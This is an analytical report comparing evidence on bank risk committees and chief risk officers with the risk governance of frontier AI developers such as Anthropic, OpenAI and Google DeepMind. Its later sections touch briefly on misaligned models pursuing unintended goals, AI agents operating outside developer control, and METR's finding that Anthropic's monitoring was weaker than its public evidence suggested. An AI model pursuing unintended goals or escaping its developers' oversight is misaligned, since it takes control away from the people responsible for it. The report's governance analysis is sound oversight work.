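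An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), gives the number of banks in each group. Of 52 banks with at least $10 billion in assets, 38 already had a committee and 14 did not. Of 23 with at least $50 billion, 19 already had a CRO and only four did not.

Risk fell at most banks after the crisis, so comparing risk before and after would have made almost any new committee look effective. The researchers therefore used difference in differences, as Chronopoulos and colleagues did for the 2018 law. They subtracted the change in risk at banks that already had a committee from the change at banks that created one. The table applies this method to volatility, the standard deviation of a bank's daily share returns, using the 2019 averages.

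| | Before | After | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already had a committee (38 banks) | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 |
| Had to add a committee (14 banks) | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 |
| Difference in differences | | | +0.4 |
| Already had a CRO (19 banks) | 3.2% | 1.7% | −1.5 |
| Had to add a CRO (4 banks) | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 |
| Difference in differences | | | +0.3 |

Volatility fell in every group of banks, but it fell less at those the law required to add a risk committee or a CRO. Neither difference was statistically significant before adjusting for size, profits, capital and other bank characteristics. After adjustment, the difference for committees shrank to 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while the difference for CROs was 0.4 points and statistically significant. That is about 23% of the median bank's volatility. Taken at face value, this result means the CRO requirement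 made these banks riskier.

The crisis probably explains this result. Risk rose more in 2008 and 2009 at the banks that already had a CRO, so it had further to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left those two years out, the estimate for CROs became slightly negative and was no longer significant.

The committees did appear to help on one measure. Moody's estimates of a bank's chance of defaulting within a year fell by about 0.2 percentage points more at banks that had to add a committee that met the law's main requirements. This is a large difference, since the median estimate was 0.4%. The 2019 paper concludes that the difference disappears when the crisis years are excluded, but one of its tables still shows a significant reduction of similar size at banks that had lacked a committee of any kind.

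#### Just above and just below the line

The researchers used a second method, regression discontinuity, which compares banks on either side of a legal threshold. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, but only the larger bank had to have a risk committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at $10 billion.

Average volatility was the same, 1.9%, at banks with $6.5 billion to $10 billion in assets and at those with $10 billion to $13.5 billion. The full test, which covered banks with $3 billion to $17 billion, also found no significant difference, but it had only about 70 yearly observations. Crossing $10 billion also subjected a bank to annual stress tests and a cap on its debit-card fees, so even a clear drop would have been hard to attribute to the risk committee.

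The researchers could not run this test for CROs because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold, two below it and one above.

#### 120 versions of the test

The 2024 article extended the data to 2018 and used five measures of risk, including tail risk, derivatives and bad loans. The researchers' summary for lawyers, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports 120 specifications, or versions of the test with different measures, methods or comparison groups. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%.

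At the usual 5% significance level, a committee or CRO with no effect would still appear, by chance, to reduce risk in about 2.5% of tests and to increase it in another 2.5%. The 3% of tests showing lower risk is therefore roughly what chance would produce. The 14% showing higher risk is well above that, but the 120 tests reuse the same few banks, so a single unusual bank could account for several of those results.

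The law does not even seem to have made banks talk about risk more. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) reports that the word "risk" appeared about twice as often in banks' shareholder documents in 2015 as in 2005, but that the increase was no greater at banks that had to add a committee or a CRO.

### Why a good committee need not lower risk

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues argued in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2026) that nobody should have expected the mandate to reduce risk. In their account, a risk committee checks a bank's risk measurements, much as an audit committee checks its accounts, so that the other directors can trust the figures. A small lender can mostly follow its bad loans through the accounts, but a bank that trades derivatives depends on figures such as value-at-risk, which follow no standard rulebook and take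 time and expertise to check.

Directors who trust their figures may decide that the bank can safely take more risk. Stulz and colleagues therefore expect a good committee to reduce only excessive risk, which they define as risk the bank isn't paid enough to take. They measure this with the Sharpe ratio, which is the return on a bank's shares above the return on a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the shares. Suppose a bank's shares earn 6% a year above the safe rate with a volatility of 30%, a ratio of 0.20. If the board then approves riskier but better-priced business, and the excess return rises to 9% and the volatility to 36%, the ratio rises to 0.25, so the bank has improved by this measure even though it has become riskier.

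A high Sharpe ratio is a reasonable goal for shareholders, but it was not Congress's goal. A strategy can have a high ratio and still expose depositors and the deposit insurance fund to a rare and very large loss.

The argument about compulsion is more persuasive. A board that decided a committee wasn't worth the directors' time has no reason to lend differently once the law requires one. A board that approves whatever the chief executive wants will probably appoint a committee that does the same. Even a board that had overlooked the benefits might use the better information a committee provides to take more risk.

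The theory also predicts which banks would choose a committee, and the evidence mostly supports this prediction. In 2006, banks were more likely to have one if they were larger or more complex, or had less capital to absorb mistakes. But by 2018, 54% of the banks with less than $10 billion in assets also had one, although Dodd-Frank had not required it. Some may have copied larger banks or expected their supervisors to ask for a committee, and neither motive fits the idea that boards carefully weigh benefits and drawbacks.

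#### Volunteers and conscripts

The researchers followed American banks from 2003 to 2018 and grouped those with more than $10 billion in assets by when they set up a committee. They treated committees formed before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as mandated. The division is rough, since a bank that set one up in 2011 might have done so without the mandate.

Mandated committees made no significant difference to any measure of risk or performance. Banks that set up a committee voluntarily had lower tail risk afterwards, but also higher volatility, a lower return on equity and lower share returns. The journal's summary says that these banks "exhibit lower risk", which is true of their tail risk but leaves out their higher volatility.

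The results were better when voluntary committees had members with relevant expertise, such as experience on another company's risk committee or as a chief financial officer. Having half the members with such expertise, rather than none, was associated with a reduction in bad loans of 0.25% of assets, which is half the 2006 average of 0.5% for banks with a committee. The Sharpe ratio was also higher, but tail risk was not significantly lower. At banks that formed a committee in 2010 or later, expertise was associated with higher loan losses and higher profits, as one would expect if these banks were taking more risk.

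Of 61 banks with more than $10 billion in assets in 2006, 24 had a risk committee. During the crisis in 2007 and 2008, those 24 did not have significantly lower volatility, tail risk or loan losses than the others, and their return on assets was lower.

#### What committee chairs described

In 2017, one of the researchers interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees, 14 of them at banks. Every chair who answered the question said the CRO was their main contact at the company. According to nearly all the transcripts from banks, the chair or other committee members spoke to the CRO between meetings without the chief executive. One chair said a CRO at a big institution could not survive if senior directors began to doubt that the CRO was being straightforward with them.

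Stulz and colleagues conclude that these committees are not rubber stamps. The interviews show that the chairs seek out information, but they provide weaker evidence that the committees use it to stop anything. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, the chairs gave an average answer of 1.7 when asked how often they disagreed with management over risk policy. A CRO may have settled most disputes before the meeting, or the committee may seldom object. The chairs were also describing their own work, and those who agreed to be interviewed, for an average of more than two hours, may run better committees than most.

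The chairs estimated that regulation took up about half of their committees' meeting time. The committees spent that time preparing for inspections, responding to the last one and, at some banks, reviewing stress tests. The evidence is less clear on whether this crowded out other subjects. The researchers used two language models to classify the transcripts from the banks by whether the committees had enough time for new or developing issues. Among the transcripts with clear evidence, the share classified as showing enough time was 38% with one model and 75% with the other.

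### Officers who promoted derivatives

The most unfavourable evidence concerns what CROs did before the crisis. The sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin examined the derivatives held by 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price, an interest rate or a borrower's ability to pay.

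Banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to heavily use newer derivatives (swaps, credit derivatives and options traded privately instead of on an exchange). They were not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and simpler. Growth alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because a growing bank would probably have held more of both kinds.

JPMorgan Chase is the study's most striking example. According to Newswise, the value of the assets underlying its credit derivatives nearly tripled in the year after it promoted a CRO in 2002, and by 2008 was more than 20 times the 2002 figure. But the whole market for credit derivatives grew enormously in those years, and JPMorgan also merged with another large bank, so the CRO explains at most part of the increase.

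#### Two proposed causes

The first explanation is that CROs had a different goal from the one regulators imagined. During the boom of the 1990s, banks saw less need for warnings about disaster, so risk managers began to promise higher profits instead. They said they could maximize risk-adjusted returns, or profit per unit of risk. On this view, a bank that stays far below its risk limits is wasting its capacity to take risk.

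Suppose a bank's directors will accept a loss of $1.2 billion in a severe recession, and its current business would lose an estimated $900 million. A cautious CRO would treat the other $300 million as a margin for error. A CRO who wants to maximize risk-adjusted returns might recommend derivatives that raise the estimated loss to $1.2 billion. If actual losses are a third higher than estimated, the bank with the cautious CRO loses $1.2 billion, which is still within the directors' limit, while the bank with the other CRO loses $1.6 billion.

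Pernell and colleagues call the second explanation "organizational licensing". Once a senior executive is in charge of risk, trading desk managers may feel that someone else is watching the risks and stop policing themselves. Appointing a CRO could then make a bank riskier even if the CRO urges caution.

Both explanations are plausible, and risk managers have told field researchers similar things. But data on the contracts banks held can't directly show what CROs recommended or what traders were thinking. The same pattern would also appear if banks that already planned to expand in derivatives appointed CROs to manage them. Pernell argues that banks instead appointed CROs in response to new laws, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 on corporate fraud. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Only about 27% of the 157 banks had a CRO by 2008, so the laws evidently left most banks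 a choice.

Pernell and colleagues also found that banks held more derivatives when bonuses made up a larger share of the chief executive's pay. A CRO who reports to such a chief executive may simply do what the boss wants.

A bank that holds more derivatives is not necessarily taking more risk. It can use a swap to protect itself against rising interest rates, and Silicon Valley Bank became more exposed when it removed its hedges. The study's argument depends on the newer contracts having created other risks, such as a counterparty that cannot pay. The argument also fits Canada less well, because many banks there appointed CROs before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell told the University of Toronto that Canadian officers might have had different goals, or that chief executives and investors there might have restrained them.

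### Why the studies disagree

#### Different officers under one title

The studies define a CRO differently. Ellul and Yerramilli included chief credit officers and chief lending officers with company-wide duties, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only executives with "risk" in their title. Some of the four banks that had to add a CRO may therefore already have had a chief credit officer doing much of the job. If so, the law mainly changed a title, and a study of the change would find no effect even if the work was valuable.

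Ellul and Yerramilli also measured how strong a risk function was, while the other two teams mostly recorded whether a committee or an officer existed. This difference probably explains why two of the studies contradict each other on derivatives. An early version of Ellul and Yerramilli's study found that banks with high scores in 2006 were less active in trading derivatives, whereas Pernell and colleagues found more derivatives at banks with a CRO. A bank could easily appoint a CRO but pay the officer modestly and give the board committee little to do. Pernell and colleagues would count that bank as having a CRO, while Ellul and Yerramilli would give it a low score.

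But nobody has shown that a law can create the strong version. A committee can meet the act's main requirements, including an independent chair and quarterly meetings, and still have little influence. The closest attempt is a test of committees that met those requirements, and the results were mixed at best.

#### Choice and compulsion

Suppose a committee reduces tail risk by 10% at complex banks and does nothing at simple ones. If most complex banks already have one, a law that makes the remaining banks do the same will have almost no effect, even though committees reduce risk at the complex banks that chose to have them. LeBow's summary gives this as one possible reason for the result, and it fits what Stulz and colleagues found about which banks adopted committees early.

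The alternative is that voluntary committees had no effect, and cautious boards were more likely to have them. The mandate studies can't rule this out, because they measure the effect only on banks that hadn't set up a committee voluntarily. For the same reason, they can't show that a bank that chose to have a strong CRO could safely do without one.

Legal requirements also don't explain why the studies disagree about the crisis. No American law required a risk committee in 2006, so the 24 banks that had one had presumably chosen to. They did no better than the rest, while the high-scoring banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's study did. The quality of the committee is a better explanation, since that study's index gave higher scores to banks with experienced committees that met often. But Stulz and colleagues tested whether expertise helped during the crisis and found no benefit.

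The comparison group is another problem, because the Fed's 2014 rule applied to banks that already had CROs as well as to those that did not. A bank that had employed a CRO since 2005 might have had to give that officer a direct line to the risk committee for the first time. If this made the bank safer, difference in differences would subtract that improvement from any improvement at banks that added a CRO, making the new CROs look ineffective.

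#### Everyday risk and rare disasters

A good CRO might let a bank take plenty of ordinary risk while protecting it from the worst losses. Stulz and colleagues found lower tail risk and higher volatility at banks with voluntary committees, which seems to fit this pattern.

Tail risk and volatility are closely related in practice. Both are calculated from daily share prices. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, tail risk, the average loss on the worst 5% of days, would be about 2.1 times volatility. In the 2019 data, average tail risk was 4.9% and average volatility 2.3%, also a ratio of 2.1. Tail risk in these studies is therefore largely another measure of how much a share price moves in a year. It is a poor guide to the once-in-twenty-years loss that a CRO is most needed to prevent. The difference between the measures also doesn't explain why the mandate studies disagree with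 the favourable ones, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with both.

#### Too few banks

Only fourteen banks had to add a committee and only four had to add a CRO, which are very small groups for measuring a modest effect. In the 2019 data, adding a committee that met the law's main requirements was associated with a 0.3 percentage point reduction in tail risk, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points either way. The true effect could therefore range from a reduction of about 1.1 points, nearly a quarter of average tail risk, to an increase of half a point.

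Ellul and Yerramilli's estimate for 1995 to 2010, a 5.4% reduction at a bank with a typically higher score, comes to about 0.25 points, which is well inside the range. Adding a committee is not the same as gaining a higher score, but the comparison shows that the mandate study could have missed a benefit as large as the one Ellul and Yerramilli reported. Its finding of no significant effect therefore does not show that the effect is zero.

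The small number of banks is an even bigger problem for the evidence that CROs increased risk. The usual statistical methods tend to understate uncertainty when a law affects only a few banks, so a result based on four banks can too easily appear statistically significant.

Most of the conflict between the studies probably comes from small samples, varying definitions of a CRO, and differences between banks that chose to strengthen their risk functions and banks that were required to. Strong risk functions may have modestly reduced risk at banks that wanted them, but the studies give no reason to think that a legal requirement did the same at other banks. A government that relies on such a requirement has to assume that it did.

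Since the 2018 law, publicly traded banks with between $10 billion and $50 billion in assets have been allowed to abolish their risk committees, so researchers could study what happens at banks that do. They may not find many, since none of the chairs whom Stulz and colleagues interviewed wanted to return risk oversight to the audit committee. Those banks would also again have chosen the change themselves, so any difference in their results could reflect their reasons for choosing it.

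## What the bank evidence can and cannot tell AI developers

At companies developing the most advanced AI models, as at banks, the people who know most about a product's dangers usually also want to sell it. Several researchers have proposed that these companies copy banks' risk arrangements, even though the evidence from banks is mixed.

### What the proposals ask for

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), an early paper by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, proposed dividing risk management among three groups. The researchers and product teams who build a model would be the first line of defence and be responsible for its risks. A risk department, with help from lawyers and security staff, would check their work as the second line, and internal auditors would be the third. Schuett expected this to expose risks that no team was covering and to give directors better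 information.

Schuett made a separate case for internal auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). They would report to the board on whether the company's risk management worked, and employees could bring them concerns. He accepted that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise bad practice. Bad practice is probably harder to recognise at an AI company than at a bank, because the AI industry has had little time to agree on what good practice is.

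*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices such as who should do the audits and how often. Outside auditors are more independent than employees, but a company may not want to show them its technical secrets. Frequent audits keep up with new models but interrupt the people building them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' published safety policies, partly on whether the company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25% on that criterion because its policy described several similar posts but no risk officer. A policy can't show whether anyone listens to the officer, so these grades have the same weakness as bank studies that only recorded whether a CRO existed.

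Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, is more concerned with what happens under commercial pressure. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) wants boards to specify who can pause a release and to require anyone overriding a pause to record their reasons first. Sharma also wants consequences for managers who bypass the rules, and an estimate of what a 90-day delay would cost.

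Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could survive such a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion. It had $131 billion on hand, so it could go a quarter without revenue and keep most of its money. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it can pay for only if it keeps growing. Executives would therefore feel pressure to release a model long before a delay threatened the company's survival.

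### What AI developers have in December 2026

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has the job most like a bank CRO's. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and handles reports that staff have broken the policy. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the officer and the chief executive together decide whether its assessment is adequate and what to do next.

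On paper, this officer has more power than most bank CROs, because American bank rules don't give CROs an explicit veto over individual loans. But the policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who appoints, pays or dismisses the officer. It also does not bar the officer from running research.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A large national bank could not make an equivalent appointment, because the OCC's standards bar front line executives from overseeing risk staff. A co-founder is probably harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee, but also has a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that each co-founder owned about 240 million shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation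 expected in October, that stake would be worth roughly $21 billion, although each has pledged to give away 80%.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, had chosen both as directors (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). One trustee is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis.

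The board and the trust normally receive a risk report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The board and the trust must also give their approval when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

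OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has shown that a formal power can be of little use. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later after employees and investors revolted, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety, so the episode did not test a safety veto, though any director considering one will remember it.

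OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has such a veto. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, explains that an agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Normally, an internal group assesses each model and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. Many of the foundation's other directors do, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

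The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* made internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, responsible for approving plans for models that reached a warning threshold. It did not name an officer with overall responsibility.

#### The law

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to prescribing the bank model. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

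Under the code, companies should divide up responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company can satisfy this part by giving oversight to a board committee and making the heads of research and products responsible for managing the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a CRO, supports and monitors their risk management, and internal or external auditors check it. The monitoring executive must not run research or product development. If a company's chief scientist did the monitoring, the company would have to show that it complied in some other way. The code also calls for adequate resources, but it does not give the board sole power to dismiss the monitoring executive.

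California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including their internal governance practices, and to report serious incidents. It does not require a risk officer, but it forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they report a serious danger. That should protect a risk officer who goes to the authorities. The largest fine for breaking the publication and reporting rules is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

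| | Board access | Power to stop a release | Protection from removal | Pay | Outside backer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief risk executive at a large US national bank | Unrestricted | No explicit veto over a loan | Board or risk committee must approve | Board or risk committee approves | OCC examiners |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Shares decisions and risk reports | Yes, jointly with the chief executive | None in the policy | No rule in the policy | Outside reviewers without legal powers |
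| Anthropic's trust | Elects and removes most directors | Approves some risk reports | Founders and employees can overrule it | Trustees have no financial stake | Large shareholders can sue to enforce its terms |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Part of the foundation's board | Yes | Members are directors, not staff | Not specified | California's attorney general |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025) | Not specified | Approve plans for risky models | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
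| Monitoring executive under the EU code | Belongs to senior management | Not specified | Not specified | Incentives should discourage excessive risk | European Commission |

Anthropic has given its officer the power to refuse a release but has published none of the protections that make refusing safer for the officer. Like a bank CRO who turns down a loan, the officer may be right to refuse and still look wrong afterwards, especially if a competitor releases a similar model and nothing terrible happens.

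### Which findings carry over

#### Lower tail risk at banks with strong risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli could link strong risk functions to lower tail risk because they had 72 banks, 16 years of filings and daily share prices. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and four took part when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the risks from AI agents inside such companies.

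Four AI companies would be too small a sample to detect a benefit of the size estimated for banks. The study of 52 banks affected by the Dodd-Frank Act had a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points for one of its estimates of tail risk. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so by a rough calculation, four companies that varied as much as the banks would give a margin of about 2.9 points. That is more than ten times the benefit implied by Ellul and Yerramilli's estimate for 1995 to 2010.

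Share prices would not help much either. Anthropic's shares had traded for only eleven days by 4 December 2026, and a single year's tail risk is calculated from its twelve or thirteen worst days. Google's and Meta's shares reflect their advertising businesses as well as AI. Even a long record would mainly measure losses to shareholders, whereas the main worry about advanced AI is harm to other people.

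AI has also had no equivalent of the 2008 crisis, which exposed differences between banks that had looked equally healthy. Researchers could count smaller incidents and failed safety tests instead, but developers choose many of the tests and decide how thoroughly to look for problems. The favourable bank result is therefore weak evidence that a risk officer would make an AI developer safer.

#### Limits in agreed units

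Bank risk officers can show directors a possible loss in dollars, a unit everyone understands even if the estimate is wrong. AI developers have no common unit for combining the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon with the risk that it sabotages its developer's work.

Anthropic has tried to define a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based partly on whether progress is twice as fast as before. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double that rate, two years' progress would happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

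But Anthropic clarified this threshold in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, AI tools that greatly speed up research do not count if other obstacles slow it by as much. There may be good reasons for that, but how a company defines its threshold can determine whether it has crossed it.

Silicon Valley Bank ended a breach of a risk limit by changing its assumption about deposits. Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy is better, because the company publishes the changes and its board has to approve them in consultation with the trust. Still, the chief executive and the scaling officer propose the rules that will constrain them. In February Anthropic also gave up a commitment to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,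 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the company had always been able to revise such commitments. Lehman's managers used the same freedom that a board has if it can rewrite a limit when the limit becomes hard to keep.

#### No measurable effect from compulsory posts

Banks that added a risk committee or CRO because of the Dodd-Frank Act did not become measurably safer. This is a reason for lawmakers not to expect much from a law that only requires AI developers to appoint a risk officer. A company could follow the EU code's example exactly and still appoint someone the chief executive ignores.

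The result does not show that a mandate would fail at AI developers. The bank study was too small to rule out a useful effect, and its banks already had examiners and capital requirements. Adding an officer where there are few other checks might achieve more, or it might achieve less because the officer would have nobody outside the company to appeal to.

Voluntary arrangements are no easier to judge. Anthropic may have created its scaling officer role because its founders were already worried about AI, just as cautious banks may have hired strong CROs. If Anthropic has fewer accidents than its competitors, the officer may not be the reason.

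#### More derivatives at banks with a risk officer

Pernell and colleagues found that banks with CROs held more of the newer derivatives, perhaps because traders stopped policing themselves. Researchers at an AI company might similarly test their own work less carefully if they believe the safety staff will catch any problem. An officer who also leads research may come to see the job as finding a way to release each model.

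This finding may simply reflect which banks appointed CROs, so it is a warning rather than a prediction. But an AI company can also reassure outsiders too easily. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic can acknowledge in its risk reports that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high while continuing to develop its models. That candour is useful, but readers may take a detailed report as evidence that the company has the danger under control.

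#### How people behave inside a company

The studies of how risk staff gain influence probably apply best to AI developers, because they concern how colleagues treat one another rather than a particular product. Like bank risk staff, an AI safety team has to learn about plans early, explain its evidence clearly and keep control of the tests it designs.

Even one developer could gather evidence through surveys. Sheedy and Griffin found that most of the variation in risk culture was between units of the same bank, so a company with dozens of teams could compare them. It could ask staff anonymously whether colleagues ignore or excuse breaches of safety rules, then check whether teams that report more of this behavior also have more incidents. Anthropic already gives its board quarterly updates on reports of broken rules, but staff who have stopped noticing breaches will not report them.

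### Who could do a supervisor's job

An AI risk officer, like a bank CRO, needs an outside authority whose objections the chief executive takes seriously. The European Commission has had the legal powers to act as that authority since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

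If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, the largest possible fine would be about $2 billion. Losing access to Europe would probably matter more to the company, much as Wells Fargo's limit on growth cost far more than the fines on Citigroup. But bank examiners visit repeatedly, know the staff and can raise a concern before a decision is final. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so an officer has few past cases to cite when predicting what it will do.

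METR has more experience of looking inside AI companies but no legal powers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents operating outside their developers' control. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part, much as bank examiners cover several banks in a horizontal review. METR (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Its updated review anticipated changes that METR expected the company to make to the public version.

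In October, METR went further in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

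A scaling officer could use that kind of outside judgement in an argument with the chief executive. It can also serve as a check on the officer, who approves the risk reports and may be too optimistic. But METR cannot order Anthropic to fix its monitoring or delay a model.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a report covers models above its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met that threshold. According to Anthropic (2026), since April the trust has also had the power to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. These rules are better than a review that depends entirely on management's goodwill, but the board could still weaken them by changing the policy, whereas a bank's board cannot vote to stop examinations.

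A regulator with the Commission's powers and METR's technical access would be much more like a bank supervisor, but that would not guarantee a risk officer much support. The Fed had legal powers over Silicon Valley Bank and detailed knowledge of it, and still let the bank's CRO post stay empty for eight months.

### Whether the model is still worth copying

The banks' failures are the best argument for copying their reforms. HBOS could easily remove a risk manager, Lehman raised risk limits to fit its deals, and breaches at Credit Suisse stayed open for months without reaching the directors. Each of these could happen at an AI developer, whatever studies of share prices show. A company can guard against them by having the board approve the chief risk officer's appointment, pay and removal, letting directors meet the officer alone, and keeping the post separate from research.

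Even weak evidence can justify these rules, because they would also cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. To use invented figures, suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If a stronger risk officer reduced that risk by 5%, similar to the modest effect in some bank studies, the expected benefit would be $50 million a year. A well-staffed risk department might cost less than that.

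The same calculation also supports the case against, because $950 million of expected loss remains, and a check this weak is far from enough for a danger of that size. If the officer's presence reassured directors or lawmakers so much that the underlying risk rose by 10%, the company would be more dangerous than it was without the officer, even after the 5% reduction. The bank model is therefore worth copying alongside outside supervision, but it could do harm if it were used as a reason to postpone that supervision.

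Competition also limits what a risk officer can achieve, because even a fully independent one has no authority over competitors. Credit Suisse would have been better off if Archegos had taken its business to another bank. An AI developer that withholds a dangerous model gains much less safety if a competitor releases a similar one, because the harm can reach everyone. Anthropic gave this as its reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest standards on its own. The argument is partly right, though it also suits a company that wants to keep releasing models.
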